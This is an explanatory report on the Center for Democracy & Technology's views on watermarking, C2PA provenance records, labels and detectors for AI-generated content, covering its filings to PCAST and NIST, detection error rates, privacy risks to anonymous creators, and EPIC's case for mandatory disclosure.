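# Center for Democracy &amp; Technology on watermarking, provenance and labeling of AI-generated content

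## What is CDT, and how do watermarks, provenance records and labels work?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), founded in 1994 and based in Washington, DC, is a nonpartisan US nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Its AI Governance Lab opened in October 2023 under Miranda Bogen and Kevin Bankston. *AI Regulation Heats Up*, a CDT newsletter from that month, lists the Lab's tasks as engaging directly with AI companies, supporting public interest advocates and guiding policymakers on standards. In an email to supporters a year later, CDT (2024) said that it takes part in multistakeholder efforts on watermarking and content provenance, but did not name them. CDT set out its views on marking AI-generated content chiefly in two filings. Its *Comments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023) went to White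 House science advisers in July 2023, and its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, in May 2024. It seems safest to credit both filings to CDT as a whole, because the first predates the Lab and the second lists Kate Ruane as its contact and does not mention the Lab.

Both filings deal with synthetic content: text, images, audio or video that AI generated or substantially altered. People can find out that content is synthetic in four main ways. A watermark is a usually imperceptible signal in the content itself that a matching detector can find. A provenance record is information attached to a file about its origin and editing history. A label is a notice that people can see or hear. A synthetic content detector is software that estimates from the content's features whether AI made it. Watermarks and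 provenance records require the cooperation of whoever builds the generator, camera or editing program. Synthetic content detectors do not, but they give an estimate rather than the match that the other two provide.

### Text watermarks

The text watermark that CDT cited in 2023 comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Later designs build on this early one, which can be explained with a few lines of arithmetic.

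A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. Just before the draw, the watermarking software uses the preceding token and a key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" part, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" part containing the rest. In the simplest version, the model can pick only green tokens. This damages predictable text, because after "Barack" a model almost has to write "Obama", and "Obama" may be red. The better version adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token. With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise about 7.4-fold. The bonus affects the choice when several words would fit, but rarely changes a word that was nearly certain.

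The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits over a finished text and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the key will land on green about a share γ of the time. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance, so z measures how unusual the surplus is. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4 as an example, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000.

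In a hypothetical passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40 / 7.1, or about 5.7. An unmarked text would score that high roughly 8 times in a billion, so the count is strong evidence that a model using this watermark produced much of the passage. It doesn't show who typed the prompt or why, or whether a person revised the result. The probability that a human wrote the passage is a different figure from 8 in a billion, because it also depends on how common watermarked text is among the texts tested. A platform that tested 10 million human-written posts with a threshold of z = 4 should expect about 300 false alarms.

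If someone rewrites the passage and the count falls to 108, the score drops to about 1.1. Roughly one in eight unmarked passages would score at least that high, so the detector finds no watermark, even though a watermarking model wrote the original. Text by a human or by a model with no watermark could get the same score, and the test cannot distinguish these cases.

Each token's color depends on the token before it, so replacing one token redraws the color of two positions. In this example, an editor without the key would need to replace about 80 well-spaced tokens to bring the expected number of green tokens down to 108, but only about 30 to bring it just below the detection threshold. The watermark survives editing better in longer and more strongly marked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green. An attacker who knows the key and makes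 the 200 most damaging changes still leaves 600 green tokens and a score of 6.3.

In their experiments with 200-token passages, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average passage had 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at the threshold of 4. Most of the passages it missed allowed little freedom of word choice, often because the model had memorized the text. Computer code poses a similar difficulty, since the first few symbols largely determine the rest.

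Human text that repeats one phrase many times can trigger a false alarm because the same green token is counted each time. Counting each repeated phrase once prevents this. The z-score formula is also an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that the z-score test is imprecise and produces more false positives than theory predicts. An exact binomial test avoids that problem by computing the chance of each count directly, but it is strictly valid only if the software colors every token independently instead of fixing the size of the green list.

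### Watermarks in images and audio

Software can slightly change many of an image's pixel values without visible effect, and it can make similar changes to a sound recording. An encoder makes these changes in a pattern that a matching decoder can read. According to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the defining feature of a watermark is that its information is in the pixels or words themselves, not in a separate field of the file. A watermark can therefore survive copying that removes those fields. Some watermarks show only that they are present, while others hold a time stamp, ownership details or an identification number.

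Developers have taken these methods further in images, audio and video than in text. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), largely leaves text aside because all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and perform worse on short passages. It also notes gaps in images, such as the lack of robust techniques for pictures in pure black and white. If the public can use a watermark decoder, an attacker can keep submitting altered copies until the decoder no longer detects the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before releasing a decoder to the public.

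### How a C2PA record works

Ordinary metadata, such as the date and camera model in a photograph's file, is easy to change without trace. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard meant to expose such changes. Users know its records as Content Credentials. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that supports the standard. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera does the following:

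1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file: details of the camera, a small copy of the picture, the action "created".
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the photograph, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data it covers. C2PA calls this link between record and file a hard binding.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
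4. It embeds the whole bundle, the manifest, in the image file.

A viewer's software then verifies the signature against the signer's certificate, looks for the certificate's issuer on a list that C2PA maintains, and recomputes the hash. The hashes won't match if someone has retouched the picture since it was signed, and the signature check will fail if someone has rewritten an assertion. A forger could still build a new record and sign it with another key, so the list of trusted issuers matters as much as the cryptography. A trusted time stamp lets software keep validating the record after the signer's certificate expires.

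When a program that supports the standard crops the photograph, it signs a new manifest that lists the old file as an "ingredient". An explainer from C2PA (2025) distinguishes a parent (the source image), a component (a clip inside a longer video) and an input (such as the prompt given to an AI generator). A viewer can follow the ingredients back through earlier versions of the file. The history can have gaps, because a program that does not support the standard will change the file without updating the record. A later signer can then issue a new record, and trust in the file depends on that signer.

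Provenance records also depend on the security of the device that signs them. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results unless its maker builds a protected area for keys into the hardware. Their conclusion carries some weight because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has reason to favor its standard.

CDT's 2023 comments describe the Content Authenticity Initiative, a related industry project, as attaching "immutable provenance signals" to images. C2PA's own term, "tamper-evident", is more exact, because changes to a signed record are detectable but anyone can delete the record. Deletion often happens without any intent to deceive. C2PA notes that social media platforms commonly lose the record when they resize or recompress uploads.

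The standard offers two ways to recover a lost record if someone has stored a copy in an online repository. An invisible watermark can hold an identifier that points to the copy. Software can also compute a fingerprint, a summary of the picture's visible features that stays similar after small changes, and search for a match. Because fingerprints also match near-duplicates, C2PA recommends that a person review the result. The records can also include the creator's name, the time and the location, which puts some people at risk if others can trace an image back to them.

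### Labels and detectors

A label may be part of the content, like a caption burned into a video or a spoken notice, or a platform may display it beside a post. It can be based on a watermark, a valid C2PA record, a detector's score or the uploader's statement, so two identical "AI-generated" labels can reflect very different evidence. A label inside a picture is copied along with it, but anyone can crop it out or add a false one. A platform's label doesn't carry over when a user downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

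Detectors use only the content itself. A developer typically trains a model on many examples of human-made and AI-generated material, and the model learns patterns that distinguish them, such as image textures or word choice. The model then gives each new item a score, and its operator chooses the cutoff above which items are flagged as AI-generated. A lower cutoff catches more synthetic content but also wrongly flags more human work. No key links the score to a particular generator, so the result depends on how closely the new item resembles the training examples. CDT called the detectors of 2023 "largely ineffective". NIST's term "synthetic content detection" also covers software that reads watermarks and metadata, so claims about "detection" may refer to quite different tools.

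### What a result proves

None of these methods shows whether content is true. An old photograph of a flood can have a valid C2PA record and still mislead when someone posts it as this morning's news, while an AI-generated diagram marked as synthetic can be accurate. C2PA says its checks establish that a record is well formed, untampered and signed by a trusted party, but not whether its statements are "true". NIST warns that technical checks can create a false sense of trust when a legitimate item appears out of context.

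| Method | What a positive result can prove | What absence means |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Very probably, a system using that watermark made or processed the content, unless someone forged or copied the mark | A person made it, an unmarked system made it, someone weakened the mark, or the detector looks for a different one |
| C2PA record | The holder of a signing key made these statements about this file, and the signed data has not changed since | Nobody added a record, or an upload, edit or deliberate removal stripped it |
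| Label | Someone chose to mark the content; the label alone proves nothing about its origin | Nobody labeled it, or the label came off |
| Synthetic content detector | Nothing conclusive; the content resembles AI-generated examples | A low score means only a weak resemblance, and a newer generator could produce the same score |

Attackers can also exploit correct results. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could use an AI tool to change one corner of the sky. The new record would correctly list an AI edit, but a platform that showed only an "AI" label would cast doubt on the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where an image was edited and, when possible, display small copies of the source images.

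## How well does CDT think these methods work, and what did it ask NIST to add?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would develop tools such as watermarks for audio and visual content. In its comments ten days later, CDT said watermarks could identify "a significant amount" of the AI-generated content that people see online, though it gave no figure. It also said that someone who wants to deceive an audience can avoid watermarks by using an open-source model configured not to add them, or by running watermarked text through paraphrasing software.

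The open-model problem is hard to fix because, as NIST explains, watermarking usually runs as separate software alongside the model, so anyone with the source code can switch it off without retraining the model. On paraphrasing, CDT cited a 2023 paper by Krishna and colleagues that also proposes a defense, in which the developer stores its model's past outputs and checks whether a suspect text is close to one of them. NIST left that idea to future work because nobody had yet studied in depth how well it worked or what privacy risks it posed.

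### What the NIST draft found and what CDT added

NIST published its draft of AI 100-4, a survey of technical methods for marking and detecting synthetic content, in April 2024. CDT filed its comments on May 31, calling the draft "nuanced and thorough" and endorsing its central conclusion that no technique is a complete solution. Most of what CDT wrote about accuracy restates the draft and relies on NIST's evidence. CDT's own points mostly concern what happens when many companies use these tools at once, and which people the errors harm.

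The draft says watermarks and provenance records are most developed for images and hardest for text. NIST explains that software can change a pixel with much less distortion than a word. CDT accepted this assessment but stressed that even image watermarks have significant limitations. NIST's final report, published that November, describes some of them. An attacker can add random noise to an image and then use software to remove the noise, which destroys the watermark and leaves a similar picture. Researchers have proved that this works against any watermark that keeps the image close to its original pixels. Watermarks that shape the whole image from the start of generation may be more secure.

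Repeated machine paraphrasing can cut the detection rate to 20% for text passages of about 225 words. In practical settings, paraphrasing only slightly affected detection of texts longer than about 400 words. In a cruder attack, the user asks the model to scatter an emoji through its answer and then deletes the emojis, so the detector computes each word's color from the wrong neighbors.

CDT misread NIST's draft when it wrote that text watermarking is "particularly ineffective" for academic writing and languages other than English, a claim it used to raise an equity concern. The passage it cited is about perplexity (how hard each next word is to predict) and burstiness (how much sentences vary in length and structure), two statistics that detectors use to guess whether a person wrote a text. The mistake is understandable, because the draft listed both statistics beside watermarks as ways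 of tracking where text came from. The final report treats them as detection features. It also gives CDT's concern better support, citing evidence that text detectors are more likely to call English writing AI-generated when the writer is not a native speaker.

CDT also repeated the draft's warning that detectors lose accuracy outside test conditions. For images from generators outside a detector's training data, NIST reports accuracies of 61% to 70% from a 2023 paper and, when the images were compressed or resized, 50% to 62% from a 2022 paper. Guessing would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. Video detectors ranged from 62% to 99% in a 2023 survey, and audio detectors from 50% to well above 90%. One audio method in the draft had a very low error rate on speech generated from text but performed poorly on imitations of a particular voice.

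Several studies found text detectors little better than chance on short passages. Given about 750 words, detectors scored a random AI text above a random human one about 90% of the time, and the best ones still did so about 80% of the time after paraphrasing. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to tell which medium is easiest to check. The wide ranges support CDT's caution, because a platform rarely knows which generator made a picture or how many times it has been recompressed.

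The draft already warned that most audio detectors were built for English and could leave people in other parts of the world less protected. CDT added the opposite risk, that detectors might disproportionately flag those people's real voices as synthetic. It also wrote that detectors will need representative training and test data to work equally well across skin tones and genders. It cited a 2023 *Guardian* article about experts' warnings that detection tools must work with dark skin. The risk is plausible, but CDT provided no measurement of its size.

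### How errors grow at scale

CDT warned that error rates "could balloon" as many platforms adopt detection and labeling, with platforms mislabeling authentic content and missing synthetic content. It gave no numbers, but suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images with a detector that catches 95% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 2% of authentic ones.

| | If 10% are synthetic | If 1% are synthetic |
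|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| Synthetic images missed | 5,000 | 500 |
| Authentic images | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| False flags | 18,000 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are false | 16% | 68% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but when synthetic images are rare, about two in three of the images it flags are authentic. To reduce that share to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one authentic image in 2,000. False accusations can be very damaging, and NIST cites students who were wrongly accused of cheating because of text detectors. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and report how much synthetic content a detector still catches. At that rate, 990,000 authentic images would produce 99 false flags.

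Checking more images increases the number of errors but not the error rate, so CDT's wording is loose. The rate can rise for other reasons. Platforms compress and resize uploads, which makes detectors less accurate. They may also need several tools, since NIST points out that a watermark often requires its own developer's detector. If a platform ran five detectors with independent errors, each with a 2% false positive rate, and flagged an image whenever any of them did, it would wrongly flag about 9.6% of authentic images. False positives are mainly a problem for synthetic content detectors, because operators can set watermark thresholds to produce far fewer of them.

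### CDT's three requests

CDT's main criticism was that the draft assessed techniques one at a time and did not explain how they would work together across the internet. It asked NIST to recommend a continuing process involving AI developers, social media services, search engines, app stores, open-source platforms, researchers, civil society and users. CDT expected this process to need repeated adjustment as people found new ways to evade detection. It wanted tools that work across platforms, because a watermark is of little use if the site where people see the image cannot detect it. It also wanted ordinary users to be able to understand the tools, since a label does little good if readers misinterpret it.

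CDT also asked NIST to say who should supply data for research. CDT counted at least eight calls for more research in the draft, on subjects such as how watermarks affect public perception, but the draft did not say who would do the work or with what information. CDT wanted AI companies and social media platforms to give independent researchers access to data, with privacy protections. Access was getting harder at the time. Meta was closing CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow how content spread on its services, and more than 300 AI researchers had signed a letter saying that companies had suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers or threatened them with legal action. CDT saw a possible model in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to give researchers access to data.

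Finally, CDT asked NIST to discuss child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII) separately. CDT considered their harms similar but thought that the right interventions could differ. An image's content is usually enough to identify it as CSAM, although NIST notes hard cases such as a fully synthetic person of uncertain age. Whether an image is NCII depends on whether the person depicted consented, which the image usually does not show, so an adult's own lawful expression can look identical to abuse. Consent can also be partial, as when someone agrees to an image being made but not distributed.

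CDT applied this difference to each of the draft's proposed safeguards. It supported removing known NCII from training data, meaning images that the developer knows the subject did not agree to. It objected to using software to detect unknown NCII, because a filter would have to infer consent and would probably remove sexual content in general, including medical, educational and artistic material. The main obstacle with CSAM is legal, because possessing the images can be a crime even for a developer who collects them to train a filter. CDT suggested that legislators might need to create safe harbors.

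CDT also proposed that image generators warn users when a prompt triggers a filter, and that they ask users whether the person depicted has consented. CDT admitted that users could easily get around the question, and it wanted research on whether either measure would help. For images already in circulation, it asked NIST to assess Take It Down and StopNCII, two services that share hashes of known images so that participating platforms can recognize copies.

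Watermarks and provenance records have a limited role here. They can help investigators distinguish AI-generated images from photographs of real victims, and they can help a person prove that a picture is fake, but they do not stop anyone from sharing it. A woman whose colleagues have seen a sexual image of her is humiliated and loses privacy even if every copy is labeled "AI-generated". NIST's draft had already acknowledged that victims experience this harm with or without labels. CDT added that marking synthetic images does not help people depicted in authentic ones. The final report also warns that offenders could put AI marks on real CSAM to make an investigation less likely.

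### Which requests NIST met

NIST's final report did not fully meet any of the three requests, but it partly addressed what CDT asked for on CSAM and NCII. NIST does not attribute changes to particular commenters, so CDT's influence on the changes is uncertain.

The report explains why these methods are hard to use at scale. For example, incompatible watermarks force users to consult several detection services, and freelance photographers may lack the tools or signing certificates that provenance records require. Much like the draft, the report concludes that adoption will depend on cooperation among the organizations that make and distribute content. It does not set up a process or name a forum for that cooperation, so it does not meet CDT's central request. NIST also kept a long list of open research questions without calling on companies to give independent researchers data.

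NIST still covers CSAM and NCII in one chapter, but the final version distinguishes them more often. It warns that safeguards may not work equally well for both and that much adult nudity is consensual or depicts no real person. NIST says that blocking keywords is likely to help less with NCII because consent is hard to determine. The final version also discusses warning messages and names StopNCII.org as a system in which victims tag images themselves, but it does not include CDT's idea of asking users about consent. NIST still describes training filters on known NCII and other sexually explicit content, the approach that worried CDT, though it acknowledges that filters can remove too much and that consent is not usually visible in an image.

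### Later evidence

Newer work supports CDT's low opinion of text watermarks but gives more reason for confidence about images, audio and video. In a 2026 Microsoft study, Young and colleagues tested how well watermarks, fingerprints and signed provenance records withstand attacks. They conclude that software can validate a file's stated origin and edits with high confidence if a secure system signs a C2PA record and a watermark lets others recover the record after an upload strips it. According to the study, fingerprints alone cannot provide the same confidence, though they can help an investigator examine a file by hand.

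That result is more favorable than CDT's comments on separate techniques would suggest, but it does not apply to an image from an open model that adds neither mark. Young and colleagues suggest that public verification tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. This would avoid many of the false flags in the example above but give no answer for many files. Their plan also depends on platforms preserving records, device makers securing signing keys and websites displaying results consistently, which supports CDT's view that no company can do this alone.

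Anthropic's watermark for its Claude models is a large practical test of CDT's claims about text. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 will watermark generated text and, where supported, add Content Credentials to files. The marking applies worldwide and covers programming tools as well as the chatbot, though some platforms and features may not support every type. Anthropic was still working to add it to earlier models. The 2023 White House commitments that CDT welcomed covered only audio and visual content, so marking text by default makes CDT's hope of identifying much AI content more realistic, though Anthropic's marking identifies only Claude's output.

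Anthropic reports limits close to those found in research on earlier text watermarks. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, describes the mark as a secret statistical pattern in word choices that survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages. Android Authority repeats Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* in which only "Mathematica" can correctly come next. Anthropic also acknowledges that code is harder to mark.

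Anthropic also limits access to its detector, which its help page describes as a private preview for eligible organizations. The company told users that a detection service for software developers would come "soon". The restriction helps protect the watermark from attackers, but it prevents most readers from checking a suspicious text themselves, which falls short of CDT's request for tools that their intended users can understand and use.

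Another problem journalists have raised is that people use Claude to correct or translate their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a communications team could put an AI signature on a press release a person drafted. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that the watermark flags text Claude only proofread, although EU law exempts such text. According to Android Authority, Anthropic says that only the corrections in a proofread text carry the watermark.

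The amount of correction therefore matters a great deal. Figures from the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues allow a rough estimate, though Anthropic's design may differ. In their tests, about 80% of a marked text's tokens were green, compared with 50% by chance. If a model chose 40 tokens in a 1,000-token human draft, the expected score would be only about 0.8, far below the detection threshold of 4. Reaching the threshold would take about 210 tokens. A full translation, in which the model chooses nearly every word, would score about 19. On these figures, Stan's concern is strong for translation and heavy rewriting but weak for light proofreading. If a detector flagged the translation, a reader could correctly conclude that Claude chose the words, but would be wrong to conclude that no person wrote the original.

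## Why does CDT welcome voluntary provenance records but warn against requiring them?

In its July 2023 comments to a working group of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, CDT argued that requiring watermarks and provenance records can silence people even when the technology works. Better technology would therefore not settle CDT's objection to a requirement. The comments focus on elections, but the reasoning about mandates applies to all images.

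CDT began with lawful reasons to generate or alter media. Its examples include parody, films that make actors look younger, and pictures of North American and European cities that researchers altered to show them bombed like cities in Syria. CDT wrote that barring or heavily restricting such work would "quickly run afoul of the First Amendment", which protects speech in the US. It cited no court decision, and the point is stronger against a ban than against a label, because the researchers could still publish their pictures with a label. A permanent caption on a film scene, however, could spoil the scene.

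CDT called the Content Authenticity Initiative "an impressive undertaking" that helps newspapers and human rights groups reassure the public about their images. But it thought that requiring such a standard, or banning the distribution of material without it, would be "deeply problematic". Either rule would suppress lawful images from people who lack the resources or awareness to use the tools, would be in danger if others could trace an image to them, or do not want to take part. CDT suggested that the government instead fund authentication research and raise awareness of voluntary projects.

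### People without the tools

CDT did not estimate how many people a mandate would exclude, but the number would be large. Castellanos and Santos (2026) write in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still has no provenance information. Both work at WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people use video to document human rights abuses. If they are right, a ban on content without a provenance record would cover most of what people post.

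Some creators could not comply with a requirement. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 report from a US nonprofit, describes a camera maker that planned to offer C2PA functions only to selected media outlets, through a separate license. It also found that C2PA had not published its criteria for the list of trusted certificate issuers. In *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, a *Fortune* article on the report, Goldman (2025) notes that small outlets and independent journalists who don't make the list could see their work dismissed. This criticism may be partly out of date, because C2PA opened a formal program for approving participants in June 2025, too late for the World Privacy Forum to review it.

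Cost is also becoming less of a barrier. Google's Pixel 10 phones support C2PA, which makes the tools available to people who have never heard of the standard. That doesn't help with older cameras or existing pictures, and WITNESS expects that a significant share of online content will always lack traceable provenance.

### A filmmaker who wants to stay anonymous

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, is about the danger to people who need anonymity. According to WITNESS (2026), about thirty experts reviewed the report and its seven scenarios. WITNESS knows the standard well because it co-chaired C2PA's task force on threats and harms (WITNESS, 2022). Mike Masnick quotes several of the scenarios at length in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*.

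In one of them, which is fictional, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled production software because her international distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, and by default the software attaches these account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition, then sends the clip to a press freedom organization abroad. She means to send it anonymously, but the file contains her name.

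She used no AI, and no law required her to use C2PA. Her distributors required it, so a legally voluntary standard had become a condition of her work. CDT's comments consider only legal mandates, not this kind of private pressure.

Removing her name would not be enough to hide her identity. The table below combines data fields that the World Privacy Forum lists with risks that WITNESS describes.

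| Data | How it could expose her | What helps | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, email address or social media account | Names her directly | Software that leaves these out unless she adds them | Her name in files she has already shared |
| Time and GPS position | Shows where she was and when | Redacting them before she sends the file | The footage itself may show the place |
| Camera model, lens model or device identifier | Matches the clip to her other work | Redaction | The editing history, much of which nobody can redact under C2PA's rules |
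| Signing certificate and software signature | Links the clip to other files signed the same way | A new certificate for each file, or one that many people share | The issuer may know who received the certificate |
| Requests to outside servers during signing | Leaves a log of her device, location and the time | Signing offline, or a service that keeps no logs | Logs survive even if she deletes the record from the file |

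Details that seem harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Suppose 20,000 people in the filmmaker's country use her software, 2% of them own her camera model, and 1% were working in that district that month. If these traits are unrelated, only about four people fit all three. In a similar example from WITNESS, a state collects an activist photographer's published records and maps the photographer's movements over several months.

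In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organization leaves its name off footage of war crimes to protect its field staff, but it can still be identified. It uses the same software to publish under its own name in places where staff face less danger. Anyone can match the software's signature in the two sets of files, and so few people in the conflict zone use that software that the match points to the organization.

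### Which safeguards would protect her?

The simplest way for the filmmaker to protect herself is to delete the whole record before she sends the clip. The press freedom organization then loses a way to check that the footage is authentic, but she can decide whether her safety is worth that loss. A ban on distributing content without a record would take that decision away from her. This is the best argument for CDT's position, because it would hold even if C2PA tools were free and everyone knew how to use them.

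Someone could recover a provenance record that a creator deleted if the software also added an invisible watermark pointing to a stored copy. These watermarks help restore records that platforms carelessly remove, but they also put people who delete records on purpose at risk. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends that software add such recovery links only when the creator opts in.

Redaction would preserve more of the evidence. For example, C2PA lets software remove the location while keeping the camera details. The World Privacy Forum points out that the new record still shows that someone removed information, and usually what type. Records of edits such as crops and color changes must stay, because C2PA considers them essential to the file's history.

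The signature is harder to deal with. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) describes a photographer who wants to prove a connection to a news agency without revealing which of its photographers took the picture. Ideally, even the agency could not tell, so no government could force it to reveal the name. C2PA's required signature makes this difficult because, as Paquin explains, people can use it to link files even when the identity information is private. The method in Google's Pixel 10 stops viewers from linking a user's images, but the certificate issuer can still trace them. That would protect the filmmaker from a curious employer, but perhaps not from a government that can pressure the issuer.

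She could also send the intact file through a secure channel to the organization, which could check it and publish a copy under its own signature. She would have to trust the organization, and it would need to create a new record instead of adding to hers. In another of WITNESS's scenarios, a local newsroom works with a foreign outlet to hide the newsroom's role in an investigation, but the provenance data reveals it.

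Viewers also face a risk, because checking a record may, depending on the software, send their internet address, approximate location and the time to an outside server. WITNESS says C2PA's specifications include no way to consent to this or refuse it. The World Privacy Forum reports that C2PA's guidance on user experience requires products to obtain creators' consent before collecting data. Both can be true, since that guidance protects creators and not viewers, and C2PA has no power to enforce it. C2PA's own *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the tracking of viewers as a potential harm.

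WITNESS's scenarios describe what could happen but don't measure how often it does. Other research also supports the concern. A presentation at an October 2025 conference of SMPTE (2025), a professional society for film and television engineers, reported "substantial privacy vulnerabilities" when news organizations use C2PA in practice.

### Is optional identity enough?

C2PA responds to these concerns that nobody has to reveal their identity. It says its workflows require no sensitive information and that creators can sign anonymously or under a pseudonym. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) praised that initiative, which predates C2PA, for not requiring people to tie their identity to their media.

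The design has also improved since CDT wrote about it. In January 2024, C2PA removed statements about identified people from its core specification, which now focuses on the software and devices that make and sign records. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, develops optional additions that name people. C2PA says these can also use a pseudonym or be anonymous.

These changes partly address CDT's safety concern, because someone with well-designed software can now use the standard without giving a name. But the fictional filmmaker's name came from one of those optional additions, which a company had turned on by default without her knowing she had a choice. Among real companies, Goldman reports that TikTok opts users in to C2PA automatically, while Meta and Adobe generally let creators choose.

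A government could also make identification compulsory. WITNESS notes that a law could require journalists to register with a national authority before they can sign their work, without any change to C2PA's specifications. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA, in its own study of potential harms, warned that governments could use digital certificates to persecute journalists. Making identity optional therefore addresses CDT's concern only as long as both lawmakers and software companies keep it optional.

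Wider adoption of provenance tools would help people who lack them, but it would do less for people who do not want to take part. Goldman reports that content from people who opt out could look less trustworthy. The pressure to take part is likely to grow as more people sign their work, because a missing record will seem more suspicious.

### Why CDT treated AI developers differently

In the same comments, CDT wanted developers of generative AI to commit to watermarking their output. This request appears under a heading that begins "Mandating transparency", but CDT called for a commitment and welcomed voluntary promises, so it is unclear whether it wanted a law. CDT did not explain how the request fits with its objection to provenance mandates.

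The two positions can be reconciled. A developer's watermark requires no money or effort from the user and can identify the tool without identifying the user. It applies only to synthetic content, so the filmmaker's camera footage would not have one. WITNESS (2023) also wanted model developers, toolmakers and platforms, rather than the people who use their tools, to be responsible for transparency.

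This reasoning works best if every user of a tool gets the same watermark. But a 30-bit watermark has about 1.07 billion possible values, enough to give each of a billion accounts its own number. A developer that kept a list of those numbers could trace any marked image to an account, and a court or government could demand the list. Users would see no difference between a shared watermark and one unique to their account. Requiring developers to add watermarks is therefore compatible with CDT's concern for anonymity only if the requirement limits what the watermark may contain, a question CDT did not discuss.

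Even a watermark that identifies nobody can hurt people who only used AI to polish their own work. The think tank CEPA warns that an employer could conclude that such an employee did not write a report, and CREATe reports that some fiction writers fear for their reputations. These writers are like the people in CDT's argument who simply do not want to take part, except that the toolmaker decides for them. They can switch to a tool that adds no watermark, unless the law requires every tool to add one.

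CDT admitted that people could also avoid watermarks by using open models. To close that gap, a legislator might require platforms to reject unmarked content. Platforms cannot reliably distinguish an unmarked AI image from an ordinary photograph, so they would have to ask photographers for proof of origin too. A rule for developers could therefore lead to the rule CDT called deeply problematic.

### EPIC's case for required disclosure

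The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another US digital rights nonprofit, is more favorable to mandates than CDT. In *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, an analysis for EPIC, Villegas Bravo (2024) argues that disclosure serves two limited purposes: it helps viewers judge what they see, and it creates evidence for people whose rights have been violated.

A clear notice tells viewers that a person in a deepfake did not say or do what it shows, so they know to check further. Villegas Bravo answers critics who object that labels reduce trust by arguing that the manipulation is what makes the content less trustworthy, so a label that lowers trust is working as intended. Provenance information could also serve as evidence, helping a defamed person prove to a judge that a video is fake or leading a copyright holder to whoever first copied a work.

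Villegas Bravo also discusses the "liar's dividend", a term from legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a real recording as AI-generated. Patchy disclosure rules can make this worse, because viewers do not know what a missing label means. WITNESS calls such denials a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. CDT recognized the problem too, writing that journalists, whistleblowers and human rights defenders already struggle to establish their credibility. The people a provenance record could endanger often have the greatest need to prove that their footage is real.

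EPIC wants regulators to require both visible notices and hidden marks. The notices should specify which parts are synthetic, so nobody mistakes an advertisement with an AI-generated jingle for one with deepfaked people. The marks should survive when people reshare a file or convert it to another format.

The argument about informed viewers largely fits CDT's position, because CDT also wanted people to know when content is synthetic, and a notice can inform them without naming anyone. EPIC's recommendations concern synthetic content, so they would not stop a photographer without C2PA tools from posting a real picture.

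The argument about evidence conflicts more directly with CDT's concern for safety. Proving that a video is fake requires information about how it was made, while suing its maker requires a name. Villegas Bravo's copyright example depends on tracing a person, but the analysis does not cover creators who need to remain anonymous. If the filmmaker's record had to be as persistent as the marks EPIC wants on synthetic content, she could not delete it. Courts could instead order a platform or AI company to identify an account holder in a particular dispute. That would keep names out of the files, but the companies would still need records that link content to accounts.

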